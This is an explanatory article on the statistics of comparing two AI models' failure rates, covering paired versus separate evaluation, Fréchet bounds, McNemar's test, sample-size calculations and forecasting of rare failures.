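# Comparing two AI models: when separate failure rates are enough and when both must be tested on the same prompts

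## What two failure rates tell you and what they leave out

Testers compare AI models by giving each one a set of prompts and measuring its failure rate, the share of outputs that go wrong. This rate depends on the mix of prompts, so the same chatbot can fail on 2% of shoppers' questions to a store and 30% of a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) in advanced physics. Testers also have to decide what counts as a failure, such as a wrong answer, a needless refusal, a dangerous instruction or a deleted file. Often a second model labels the outputs, and it also makes mistakes. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), automated labels agreed with human ones on 80% of responses.

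People choosing between two models usually compare their failure rates, and often that is enough. But some choices depend on whether the models fail on the same prompts or on different ones. Finding that out requires paired evaluation, in which a tester runs both models on the same prompts and matches their results prompt by prompt. In separate evaluation, each model gets its own sample of prompts, so two laboratories can each test one model without sharing prompts. Paired evaluation takes more coordination and is impossible in some settings, so it helps to know which choices depend on it.

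### One pair of rates, two very different tables

A company tests models A and B on the same 1,000 prompts to choose one to answer its customers. A fails on 60 prompts (6%) and B fails on 50 (5%). A joint table shows how many prompts both models failed, only A failed, only B failed, and neither failed. Many joint tables fit these two failure rates, including the two below.

| Prompts on which | Table 1 | Table 2 |
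|---|---|---|
| both models fail | 45 | 0 |
| only A fails | 15 | 60 |
| only B fails | 5 | 50 |
| neither fails | 935 | 890 |

The overlap is the share of prompts on which both models fail. It is 4.5% in table 1, where A fails on nearly every prompt that B fails on, and zero in table 2. A prompt is discordant if exactly one model fails on it. Table 1 has 20 discordant prompts and table 2 has 110.

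Given the two failure rates, the number of prompts on which both models fail, k, determines the rest of such a table. A fails alone on 60 − k prompts, B fails alone on 50 − k, and neither fails on 890 + k. So A fails alone on 10 more prompts than B does, whatever k is. Much of what follows is about whether a choice depends on this difference or on k.

How large can k be? It cannot exceed 50, because B has only 50 failures to share. It can be zero, because 60 + 50 failures fit into 1,000 prompts with room to spare. With failure rates of 70% and 80% they would not fit, and the models would have to fail together on at least half the prompts. In general, for failure rates a and b,

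max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ overlap ≤ min(a, b).

These are the Fréchet bounds, and for A and B they run from 0 to 5%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, traces the bounds to Maurice Fréchet in 1951 and the idea behind them to George Boole in 1854. Nobody can tighten them without more information, because each end of the range is possible given the two failure rates alone.

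A common way to estimate the overlap is to assume the models fail independently and multiply their failure rates, which gives 6% of 5%, or 0.3% (3 prompts in 1,000). This is a guess about k, and when failures are rare it is always close to the bottom of the possible range. Table 1 has fifteen times as many joint failures. Testing the models separately on more prompts doesn't narrow the range. A million prompts per model would measure the two rates more precisely, but the overlap could still be anywhere from 0 to about 5%. Manski calls this an identification problem because, unlike statistical imprecision, it remains no matter how large the sample gets.

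### Why the overlap drops out when one model serves every prompt

Suppose the company will use one model for every prompt, and its loss on a prompt (the cost it assigns to the outcome) depends only on what that model does. If every failure costs $1, A's failures cost 45 + 15 = $60 per 1,000 prompts under table 1 and 0 + 60 = $60 under table 2. B's cost 45 + 5 = $50 under table 1 and 0 + 50 = $50 under table 2. B is the better choice, saving the company $10 per 1,000 prompts whichever table is true.

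The general proof is one line of algebra. Write x for A's result on a prompt, y for B's result, p(x, y) for the share of prompts with that pair of results, and ℓ(x) for the loss when A serves and produces x. The expected loss from choosing A is then

Σₓ Σᵧ ℓ(x) p(x, y) = Σₓ ℓ(x) [Σᵧ p(x, y)] = Σₓ ℓ(x) p_A(x),

where p_A(x) is the share of prompts on which A's result is x. Because ℓ(x) does not change with y, it moves outside the inner sum. The inner sum then adds up everything B might have done and leaves only A's marginal failure distribution, meaning whatever one can say about A's failures without mentioning B. The same steps work for B. The joint shares have disappeared from both expected losses, so they cannot affect which is smaller. The proof assumes nothing about whether the models fail independently, and x can be a grade or a sum of money as easily as a pass or a fail.

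The argument also applies to measures other than expected loss. A company concerned about the worst 1% of its losses still needs to consider only the losses the chosen model would produce, which it can estimate from that model's own record.

Economists who study medical treatments and social programs rely on the same result. Manski considers a planner who wants the best mean outcome and must give everyone the same treatment, when each person's treatment affects only that person. Research for such a planner should aim to learn the mean outcome of each treatment. Yu (2013), in *Marginal Quantile Treatment Effect*, likewise notes that the outcome distribution under each program is more relevant to a planner choosing between two programs than the distribution of individual gains. Economists had little choice but to study each treatment's outcomes separately, because a patient who takes a drug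 cannot also go without it. Even a perfect randomized trial never reveals both outcomes for one person. A tester of AI models can usually run both on the same prompt, and so has to decide whether doing so is worthwhile.

One of Manski's conditions, applied to models, is that a model's answer to one prompt should not alter the next prompt. In a long conversation it does, so the unit should be the whole conversation, and the failure rate should count failed conversations. Another condition, that everyone get the same treatment, can be relaxed. Manski (2005), in *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*, shows that a planner who can observe some attributes of each person does best by grouping people by those attributes and choosing the treatment with the highest mean welfare for each group. A company that can tell coding prompts from billing prompts therefore needs each model's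 failure rate on each kind. It does not need results from both models on the same prompts, because it is still choosing a single model for each kind.

The company cannot learn from separate failure rates how many customers a switch from A to B would help. B fixes 15 failures and introduces 5 in table 1, but fixes 60 and introduces 50 in table 2. Yu, citing earlier work by Manski, points out that the two marginal distributions and the distribution of individual differences don't determine each other. The average difference, however, always equals the difference between the averages, which here is 10 failures per 1,000 prompts. Separate rates are therefore enough for a company that pays only for failures.

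### When some failures are worse than others

The proof holds even when some failures matter more than others, because ℓ(x) can be any loss. A company may, for instance, count one disaster as worse than fifty minor failures. To see how much you can learn from separate distributions, suppose the failures of A and B per 1,000 prompts come in three grades of severity.

| Severity | A | B | A, this bad or worse | B, this bad or worse |
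|---|---|---|---|---|
| minor | 40 | 36 | 60 | 50 |
| serious | 15 | 11 | 20 | 14 |
| severe | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

At every grade, B produces failures that bad or worse less often than A does. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. It settles the choice for anyone who thinks that worse failures cost more, even if people disagree about how much more. To see why, let the three grades cost c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ c₃. A model's total cost is

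c₁ × (minor or worse) + (c₂ − c₁) × (serious or worse) + (c₃ − c₂) × (severe).

Every failure adds c₁ to the total, and more severe failures also add the extra cost of each higher severity level. None of these three amounts is negative, and B has the smaller count multiplying each one. With costs of 1, 10 and 100, A's total is 690 and B's is 446. A company that especially wants to avoid severe failures might square those costs to 1, 100 and 10,000, which makes the totals 51,540 and 31,136. Aversion to large losses increases only the extra costs at the higher levels, where B also has fewer failures.

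Often neither model dominates the other. Suppose B's 50 failures were instead 35 minor, 7 serious and 8 severe. B would then fail less often overall but more often severely. If minor, serious and severe failures have weights of 1, 2 and 3, B still does better, with a total of 73 to A's 85. With weights of 1, 10 and 100, B does worse, at 905 to 690. So the company has to decide how much weight to give a severe failure, which a paired test can't determine. It still doesn't have to know whether the two models' severe failures fall on the same prompts.

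A weaker condition, second-order stochastic dominance, can rank the models in some of these cases. Suppose two models each fail on 60 prompts, one always with severity 2, the other half the time with severity 1 and half with severity 3. Neither dominates in the first-order sense, but the first dominates in the second-order sense because it does less total harm whenever harm rises faster than severity. If harm is severity squared, for example, the totals are 240 for the first model and 300 for the second. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) uses second-order dominance to choose between language models because the first-order comparison does not capture the bad tail of metrics such as toxicity. The second-order comparison still needs only each model's own distribution of severities, so the prompts don't have to be matched.

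### Where separate rates stop being enough

So far we have assumed that the loss depends only on the chosen model's result. This assumption can fail when people already rely on A. If B replaces A, a failure on a prompt that A handled correctly (a new failure, or negative flip) may do more harm than a familiar one, because users have stopped checking that kind of answer. Table 1 has 5 new failures and table 2 has 50, so a moderate extra penalty for each makes the switch worthwhile under table 1 and a mistake under table 2. However, separate distributions still suffice when a loss that depends on both models' results is additive, meaning that it splits into a term for A plus a term for B, as the bail decisions example will show.

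Separate failure rates are also not enough if you plan to use both models. If B takes over whenever A fails, customers go without a good answer on 45 prompts in table 1 and on none in table 2. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives a real example with 15 models. The best model scored 90.5%, so from that score alone, the all-fail rate (the share of questions on which every model fails) could be anything up to 9.5%. In the matched results, it was 1.6%. A majority vote of the 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. You can't calculate the all-fail rate or the majority-vote score from the 15 separate scores.

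Some rankings use a win rate, the share of prompts on which judges prefer one model's output to the other's, which depends on both models' outputs for each prompt. When outputs either pass or fail, B wins wherever only A fails, and it has 10 more wins than A in every table. But B's share of the discordant prompts is 75% in table 1 (15 of 20) and only 55% in table 2 (60 of 110). With graded outputs, even the order of the models can change.

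Testers also run both models on the same prompts to reduce noise, whatever the loss. With only 1,000 prompts, a gap of 10 failures could be luck. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes between noise from sampling questions and noise from a model's varying answers to the same question. Comparing models on the same questions can greatly reduce the first kind, which sometimes lets testers detect differences several times smaller. Testers then need fewer prompts, but they are still measuring a difference in failure rates, and the choice that follows from it is the same. If separate rates would settle the choice given unlimited prompts for each model, pairing only adds precision. If the choice would still depend on k, the tester needs the joint table.

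### The same distribution, or the same prompts?

Separate failure rates can also mislead when they come from different mixes of prompts. Suppose 80% of the company's prompts are easy and 20% are hard. A fails on 2% of the easy ones and 22% of the hard ones, which averages to 6%. B fails on 1% and 21%, which averages to 5%, so B is better on both kinds. If one laboratory tests A on the company's ordinary mix and another tests B on a set in which half the prompts are hard, B's reported failure rate is 11%, nearly double A's. A company that relies on the two reports would then pick A, the worse model.

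To compare two models' failure rates, the company needs to test them on prompts from the same distribution, but the prompts themselves can differ. Two random samples of 1,000 from one customer log give comparable rates even if they have no prompt in common. In his 2005 book, Manski states the corresponding assumption for treatments, that the people studied have the same distribution as the people the planner will treat, and concedes that it is often optimistic.

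Using identical prompts guarantees only that both models faced the same work. If the prompts were logic puzzles and customers ask about refunds, the results may be a poor guide, whether or not they are matched by prompt. A joint table also requires matched records. If a leaderboard runs every model on the same questions but publishes only the totals, its readers have only separate failure rates.

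### Why models fail together

The mix of easy and hard prompts also explains why assuming independence usually gives a poor estimate of the overlap. If A and B fail independently of each other within each kind, they would both fail on an average of 0.16 of the 800 easy prompts and about 9.2 of the 200 hard ones. The total of 9.4 joint failures is about three times the 3 predicted by multiplying the overall rates. The difference arises because both models do badly on hard prompts, even though neither has copied the other. The overlap therefore depends on the share of hard prompts, and would rise from 0.9% to 2.3% if half the prompts were hard.

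*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that real models share many errors. On a leaderboard of four-option questions covering 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often. The 60% figure covers only prompts in the top cell of the joint table, where both models fail, so it doesn't show how many prompts are in that cell.

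In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), Tieman and Markou use a measure that includes the size of that cell. They ran 38 models five times on each question of ten benchmarks and counted how often both answers in a pair were wrong in the same way, among pairs with at least one wrong answer. Their chance baseline begins with the share of joint failures that independence predicts among such pairs, ab/(a + b − ab). For A and B that is 2.8%, but the actual share is 69% in table 1 and zero in table 2. Even the pairs of models whose writing differed most agreed in error more often, on average, than the baseline predicts. But the baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so questions that are hard for both models add to the excess.

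*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) examines how much of the excess correlation comes from differences in question difficulty. It reanalyzes the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing each question its own difficulty. The excess correlation shrank substantially, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative. But the paper also shows that because analysts have to infer difficulty from the models' own results, they can't distinguish a hard question from a weakness shared by every model in the data. When the data included only OpenAI's models, those models seemed nearly uncorrelated, and the correlation emerged as Jo and colleagues added models from other developers. The dispute matters less than it may seem for a company choosing between A and B, since joint failures do the same harm whatever causes them.

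### From fixed failures to failure probabilities

So far we have assumed that a model either always fails on a given prompt or never does. This is accurate when the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), as in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), because the output for a given prompt is then fixed and only the choice of prompts is random. Chatbots more often draw tokens at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled output shows a given behavior. When the behavior is a failure, this is the per-prompt failure probability. Even a small probability can matter, because a model that refuses a dangerous request on most tries sometimes complies on another. The temperature setting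 controls how random the sampling is. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), a small Gemma model given fixed prompts failed about 6.8% of the time at a temperature of 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0.

A model's failure rate is the average of its failure probabilities on individual prompts. A's 6% might mean that it always fails on 60 prompts in 1,000, or that it has a 6% chance of failing on each prompt. If customers take the first answer, the expected number of failures is the same in both cases. If they can try again, a second try never helps on prompts where A always fails, but with a uniform 6% chance, both tries fail only 0.36% of the time. A's marginal failure distribution, which is the spread of these probabilities across prompts, can therefore contain information that the failure rate leaves out, but it still contains nothing about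 B.

Sampling each prompt only a few times can miss prompts that fail occasionally. A prompt with a 2% failure probability has about a 90% chance of passing five trials. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* tries to predict from five outputs per prompt which prompts will reveal failures when sampled more. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* concludes that testing each prompt only a few times substantially underestimates risk. That seems right about individual prompts, but one output from each of many randomly drawn prompts still gives an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate. A company that only wants to compare A's rate with B's can therefore spend its budget on more prompts instead of more samples of each.

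Random sampling makes the counts in the joint table change from run to run. If each model draws its own random numbers, the expected overlap is the average, over prompts, of A's failure probability times B's. If A has a 6% chance of failing on every prompt and B has a 5% chance, the expected overlap is 3 prompts in 1,000, the same as under independence. If every probability is 0 or 1, the overlap can be anything the Fréchet bounds allow. Jo and colleagues prove that any pattern of joint success and failure can arise from models that behave independently given each item's probabilities. A tester who knows both models' probabilities on each prompt can work out the expected table, but knowing only how many prompts carry a 1% or 50% risk for each model is not enough, because the prompts that are risky for A may or may not be the ones that are risky for B.

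## Comparing two models on a benchmark: the same choice from fewer prompts

Separate failure rates are enough for a company that pays the same for every failure, but in a small sample the worse model can look better. Suppose A's true failure rate on customers' prompts is 6% and B's is 5%. If the company tests each model on its own 1,000 random prompts, there is about a 16% chance that A will look better. If it tests both on the same 1,000 prompts, and their failures overlap as heavily as in table 1, the chance is about 1%. Both designs estimate the same gap of one percentage point, and with enough prompts the company would choose B under either.

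### Why shared prompts reduce noise

Let x be 1 if A fails on a prompt and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be the same for B. The average of x − y over all prompts is the difference in failure rates, a − b. How far a sample's average tends to be from the true average depends on the variance of the results, which is their mean squared distance from their average. For a pass-or-fail result, the variance is the failure rate times the success rate, which is 0.0564 for A and 0.0475 for B.

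If each model gets its own n prompts, luck in one sample has no connection with luck in the other, and the variances add up:

Var(separate) = [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / n.

If both models get the same n prompts, a sample with unusually many hard prompts raises both failure rates, and some of that bad luck cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other:

Var(paired) = [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) − 2 Cov(x, y)] / n.

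The covariance, Cov(x, y), equals the overlap minus ab, the overlap expected if the two models failed independently. So k, the number of joint failures, doesn't affect which model is better, but it greatly affects how easily a tester can find out. In table 1 the overlap is 4.5% and ab is 0.3%, so the covariance is 0.042. Subtracting it twice reduces the numerator from 0.1039 to 0.0199.

The standard error of the estimated difference is the square root of its variance, and z is the observed difference divided by the standard error. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen 5% of the time if the two models had equal failure rates.

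| 1,000 prompts per model | Covariance | Standard error (points) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate samples | none | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| same prompts, table 1 | 0.042 | 0.45 | 2.24 |
| same prompts, table 2 | −0.003 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The observed gap is one point in every row, but only table 1 gives good evidence that it isn't luck.

### McNemar's test

There is a quicker way to get the paired results, which Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The tester counts the prompts on which only A failed and those on which only B failed. If the models have equal failure rates, a discordant prompt is equally likely to be either kind, like a coin toss. Table 1 has 20 discordant prompts, and A lost 15 of them, so

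z = (15 − 5) / √(15 + 5) = 2.24.

In table 2 the split is 60 to 50, so z = 10 / √110 = 0.95. A lead of ten is much less surprising in 110 coin tosses than in 20.

Prompts on which both models fail, or neither does, don't show which model is better, because they change both failure rates equally. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, therefore treats the number of discordant items, those on which only one model fails, as the effective sample size. That is right for choosing between the models, but the size of the gap also depends on the total number of prompts. If one model alone fails on 15 prompts and the other alone fails on 5, the gap is one percentage point in 1,000 prompts and 0.01 percentage points in 100,000.

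With few discordant prompts, the normal approximation behind z becomes rough. The exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, but Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found it too cautious. In their calculations for up to 100 pairs, the exact test's false-alarm rate never reached 4%, although the target was 5%. They recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5% in their 9,595 scenarios. The choice can matter in borderline cases. In one of their examples, 161 cancer patients had 22 discordant results, split 16 to 6. The p-value (the chance of a split at least that lopsided if there were no real difference) was 0.053 by the exact test and 0.035 by mid-p. For table 1 the two versions give 0.041 and 0.027, so both find a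 significant difference.

Using a test for separate samples on paired results is a mistake, even though the failure rates that go into it are correct. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) calls such a test "both invalid and less powerful" for its comparison of three sets of instructions for classifying the same documents. The test leaves out the covariance between the two sets of results, so it overestimates the noise when failures tend to fall on the same prompts and underestimates it when they tend to fall on different ones.

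### How many prompts each design needs

Before running a test, a company can work out how many prompts it needs. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of a significant result if the true gap is δ. Then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² V / δ²,

where V is the top of the relevant variance fraction. The 0.84 is there because a test whose expected z is exactly 1.96 would succeed only half the time. For a gap of one point, δ is 0.01. If the failures overlap as in table 1, the company needs about 1,600 prompts, which means grading about 3,100 outputs. With separate samples it needs about 8,200 prompts per model and has to grade over 16,000 outputs.

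Table 1's result, with a z of 2.24, was slightly lucky to reach significance. If the true rates and overlap are those in the table, the formula gives a new test on 1,000 prompts only about a 61% chance of doing so.

The company can't work out how many paired prompts it will need from the two failure rates alone, because V depends on the overlap. It can estimate the overlap from a small paired trial or from earlier results. The sensitivity of a finished benchmark also depends on how often the models disagree, not just on the number of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the smallest gap a paired test would detect 80% of the time is about 1.3 points at table 1's rate of disagreement and 2.9 points at table 2's. In the video audit, some variants of a system disagreed on only 2.5% to 7.5% of items, and a gain of 3.0 points between them was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points between variants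 that disagreed more often.

### Noise from prompts and noise from outputs

These formulas are old, but developers of language models often published benchmark scores without error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) set out the methods for this field, and much of the later work on evaluation statistics builds on it. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool, because people want to know how a model will do on other questions of the same kind. He advises developers to publish the paired difference between two models, its standard error and the correlation between their scores. When both models have already answered the same questions, the paired analysis gives the extra precision without further testing.

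In Miller's example of two models whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12, according to the paper's own formula. Miller instead reports a reduction of a third, to 1/9. The error carries over into a sample-size example, which concludes that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions. The corrected figure is about 730, so pairing helps more than the paper suggests.

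Pairing removes only the noise that comes from the choice of prompts. Write p and q for the two models' failure probabilities on a given prompt, and suppose that the tester draws K outputs from each model on each prompt. The variance of the paired difference is then

[ Var(p − q) + mean of p(1 − p) / K + mean of q(1 − q) / K ] / n.

The first term is noise from the prompts, and it is small when the same prompts are risky for both models. The other two are noise from the outputs, which pairing does not change if the models use independent random numbers. Coupled generation, covered under head-to-head rankings, is the exception. Adding prompts reduces all three terms, but a benchmark has a limited number of questions. Averaging over more outputs per question can still reduce the output noise.

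*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, as an example. The standard error is about 4 points for a model that solves half of them, and about 6 points for the difference between two such models tested separately. The table shows roughly how large an observed gap must be to be significant.

| HumanEval | One output per problem | Averaged over many outputs |
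|---|---|---|
| separate comparison | 11 points | 8 points |
| paired comparison | 8 points | 2–4 points |

Pairing and averaging help about equally on their own and far more together, because each leaves behind the noise that the other removes.

A second example in that paper uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, to compare two training runs that began from the same model. One run scored higher throughout, but the gap was indistinguishable from luck in an unpaired analysis. A paired analysis gave a z of 1.7, still short of significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions from each run raised z to 3.5.

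Across many benchmarks and models, the paper found that output noise is usually larger than prompt noise in paired comparisons. It also found that, as a rule of thumb, the paired variance with one output per question is about a(1 − a) / n, half of what separate samples of that size would give. This result follows if two similar models have the same failure probability on each question and most of these probabilities lie near 0 or 1. The rule fits less well on multiple-choice tests when models are close to guessing, because their errors are then nearly independent.

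Miller advises against turning down the temperature to remove output noise, as some testers do. A question that the model got right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right, and a question it got right 40% of the time may become one it always gets wrong. The noise is then in the differences between questions, where averaging repeated outputs can't reduce it, and the failure rate can change. If customers will use the model at its normal temperature, the company should test it at that temperature too.

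Averaging can make a trivial difference statistically significant. If one model answers every true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 61%, a tester with enough outputs can establish that the second is better. But a company that takes a majority vote over many outputs would get nearly every answer right with either model. The tester should measure the failure rate for the way the company will use the model.

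### How much pairing saves on real leaderboards

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured the savings on real results from five small open-weight models on four benchmarks, which gives 40 comparisons. Separate samples would have needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions per model as a paired test, close to the factor of two that the rule of thumb predicts. The ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and closely followed 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. This follows from the variance formulas when the failure rates are nearly equal, because pairing then multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ. In table 1, ρ is 0.81, so the formula predicts a ratio of about 5.3, and the actual ratio is 5.2.

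Kotawala attributes the formula for separate samples to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula already includes the covariance. The 2.15 therefore measures how much pairing saves over separate testing, not an improvement on Miller's advice.

Even with pairing, many gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably. Kotawala calls a comparison unresolved if the benchmark has too few questions to give a test an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the observed size. By this standard, 11 of the 40 comparisons were unresolved, including all seven with gaps of two points or less and none with gaps above five. The standard is stricter than statistical significance because it requires a z of about 2.8, and the comparison in table 1 would not meet it. For a single comparison, it adds no information to the p-value, as Kotawala acknowledges, but it shows how much larger the benchmark would have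 to be. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning with 10,042 questions, Gemma-7B beat Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points, which was borderline significant. Resolving a gap of that size would take about 20,000 questions.

On another leaderboard, for MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions in 14 subjects), the number of questions needed to separate two adjacent models depended heavily on how correlated their results were. The top two models were versions of the same model, and their results had a correlation of 0.92, so about 1,700 questions were enough to resolve their gap of 1.2 points. The models in fifth and sixth place were 1.9 points apart, but their results had a correlation of only 0.45, so resolving that larger gap required about 5,800 questions.

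Kotawala also warns that people can easily underestimate the required sample by half. To adjust for pairing, they may take the number of prompts per model from a calculator meant for separate samples and multiply it by 1 − ρ. This works if the calculation includes the noise in both models' results. If it includes only one model's noise, the answer is half what it should be, which for table 1 means about 770 prompts instead of 1,600.

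The paper says that two popular tools, G\*Power and the pwr package for R, return the smaller figure and so make this error more likely. Published examples of their output contradict this. In UVA StatLab's *Proportion tests*, pwr gives 568 people per group to tell 5% from 10% with 90% power, whereas allowing for noise in only one group would give 284. In UCLA's *two independent proportions power analysis*, G\*Power gives 121 per group, whereas the formula that allows for noise in only one group gives about 59. The arithmetic behind the warning is sound, but users of these two tools can apply the adjustment safely. With any other calculator, it is worth checking one known example first.

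### When pairing gains nothing or misleads

If the two models' failures are uncorrelated, the covariance is zero and a paired test is exactly as noisy as a separate one with the same number of prompts per model. This happens, for instance, when no prompt is harder than another for either model. If the models fail on the same prompts less often than chance would predict, as in table 2, pairing is slightly worse and needs about 8,600 prompts, compared with 8,200 per model for separate testing. The difference is small because rare failures seldom coincide even by chance, so the overlap can't fall much further. Pairing doubles the variance in the worst case, when each model fails on half the prompts and they never fail on the same one.

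Even then, a paired test can be cheaper because it needs fewer different prompts. Under table 2, it uses 8,600, compared with 16,300 for separate testing. Pairing saves money if the main expense is writing prompts or working out the correct answers, but separate samples are slightly cheaper if prompts are free and grading outputs is expensive.

A more common problem is that prompts come in groups. Ten questions about one passage, or ten rewordings of one request, provide less information than ten unrelated prompts, because a model that misreads the passage may fail on all ten. Miller found that ignoring this grouping on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, made the standard error of a model's score about a third of what it should have been. Pairing doesn't solve the problem, because the differences between two models' scores can also be correlated within a group.

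The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of prompts per group and r is the correlation between differences within a group. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in table 1 were 100 requests with ten rewordings each, and r were 0.1. The variance would be 1.9 times as large, and z would fall from 2.24 to about 1.6. The result would no longer be significant, even though the joint table would be the same.

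*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses six rewordings of each question to test whether further training has changed a model's behavior. It treats each question, with all its rewordings, as one unit in the statistics to avoid false precision.

On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala's count of unresolved neighboring pairs among the top ten models rose from four of nine to six when the analysis grouped questions by subject. The largest change was for two models 6.6 points apart. The number of questions required to separate them rose from 433 to 13,621 because their differences were concentrated in certain subjects. Grouping by subject treats the 14 subjects as a random sample of many possible ones, which makes sense for someone who wants to know which model is better in general. A company whose customers ask about those same subjects in the same proportions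 has no reason to treat the choice of subjects as random, so the smaller number of questions is closer to what it needs.

### Why overlapping error bars don't show a tie

Leaderboards that show uncertainty usually give each model its own error bar, often a 95% confidence interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. In table 1, A's interval runs from 4.5% to 7.5% and B's from 3.6% to 6.4%, so each contains the other model's failure rate. The paired interval for the difference runs from 0.1 to 1.9 points and excludes zero, although a reader who saw only the separate intervals would naturally call the result a tie.

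Requiring that two models' error bars don't overlap is too strict a test for a difference, even with separate samples. If both models have a standard error of s, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are 3.9s apart. But a gap of 2.8s is significant, because the standard error of the difference is only √2 × s, since the two samples are unlikely to both be far off in opposite directions. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives an example with intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap even though the difference has a p-value of 0.03. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* describes a rule of thumb that two averages differ significantly if they are about three standard errors apart. The rule applies only to groups made up of different people.

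With shared prompts, an even smaller gap can be significant. At table 1's correlation of 0.81, about 1.2s is enough. The error bars don't show the covariance, so a reader who has only the two bars can't work out whether the difference is significant unless the 95% intervals are completely separate. In that case the difference is significant whether or not the test was paired, because the standard error of a difference can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors.

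A non-significant difference doesn't show that the models are equal either. In table 2 the paired interval runs from about −1.1 to 3.1 points, so B could be slightly worse than A or a good deal better. To show that two models are practically equal, a tester has to decide in advance what gap is too small to matter, then collect enough prompts for the whole interval to fit inside that margin. Kaplan does this when looking for changes in behavior, and reports how large a change could have gone unnoticed. A company that has to choose today doesn't need a significant difference. If the models cost the same and it has no other reason to prefer A, it should pick B based on either table, because B had fewer failures.

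## Rare failures at large scale: when one model's own distribution is enough

A benchmark of 1,000 prompts can barely distinguish a 6% failure rate from a 5% one. It is little help in comparing failures that happen once in a million prompts, because neither model is likely to fail during the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model for which one prompt in a hundred million makes it likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

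*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Erik Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposes a way to predict such failures. The highest per-prompt failure probabilities in a small test may indicate how high these probabilities will go in a large deployment, even if no failures occurred in the test.

### Three measures of risk

Write p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for one model's failure probabilities on n prompts. Jones and colleagues define three measures:

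- The worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities.
- The behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose failure probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%.
- The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure if users send each prompt once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of failing on one prompt and a 0.01% chance on each of 999 others. Its worst-query risk is 20%, its behavior frequency at a threshold of 10% is one in 1,000, and its aggregate risk is about 28%. Without the risky prompt, the aggregate risk would still be nearly 10%, because the small chances on the other 999 prompts add up.

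Each of these formulas involves only one model, so a company can compare separate forecasts for A and B, as long as both are based on prompts from the same distribution.

### Two models with the same average failure rate

Is each model's average failure rate enough? Suppose A has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each prompt, while B always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest.

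| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| average failure rate | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| chance of any failure, a million independently drawn prompts | 63% | 63% |
| chance of any failure, 1,000 distinct prompts sent 1,000 times each | 63% | 0.1% |
| expected number of failures, either way | 1 | 1 |
| share of prompts that fail more than half the time | 0 | 1 in a million |

A produces a million outputs in either case, each with the same one-in-a-million chance of failing, so its risk of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. B's risk depends on how many times users draw a new prompt. With a million draws it is also 63%, but with 1,000 draws it is only 1 − 0.999999^1,000, or about 0.1%. B's expected number of failures is still one with 1,000 draws, because if one of those prompts is bad, B fails on it 1,000 times.

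In general, if users send each of d independently drawn prompts r times, the chance of no failure is

[mean of (1 − p)^r]^d.

This depends only on the average of p when r is 1, but also on how p is spread across prompts when r is larger. If the first failure does nearly all the damage, as when a secret leaks, a company whose users repeat prompts should choose B. If every failure does the same damage, the company has no reason to prefer either model.

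The choice still doesn't depend on the joint distribution. A third model that also always fails on one prompt in a million would have a 0.1% risk with 1,000 repeated prompts, whether its bad prompts were the same as B's or entirely different.

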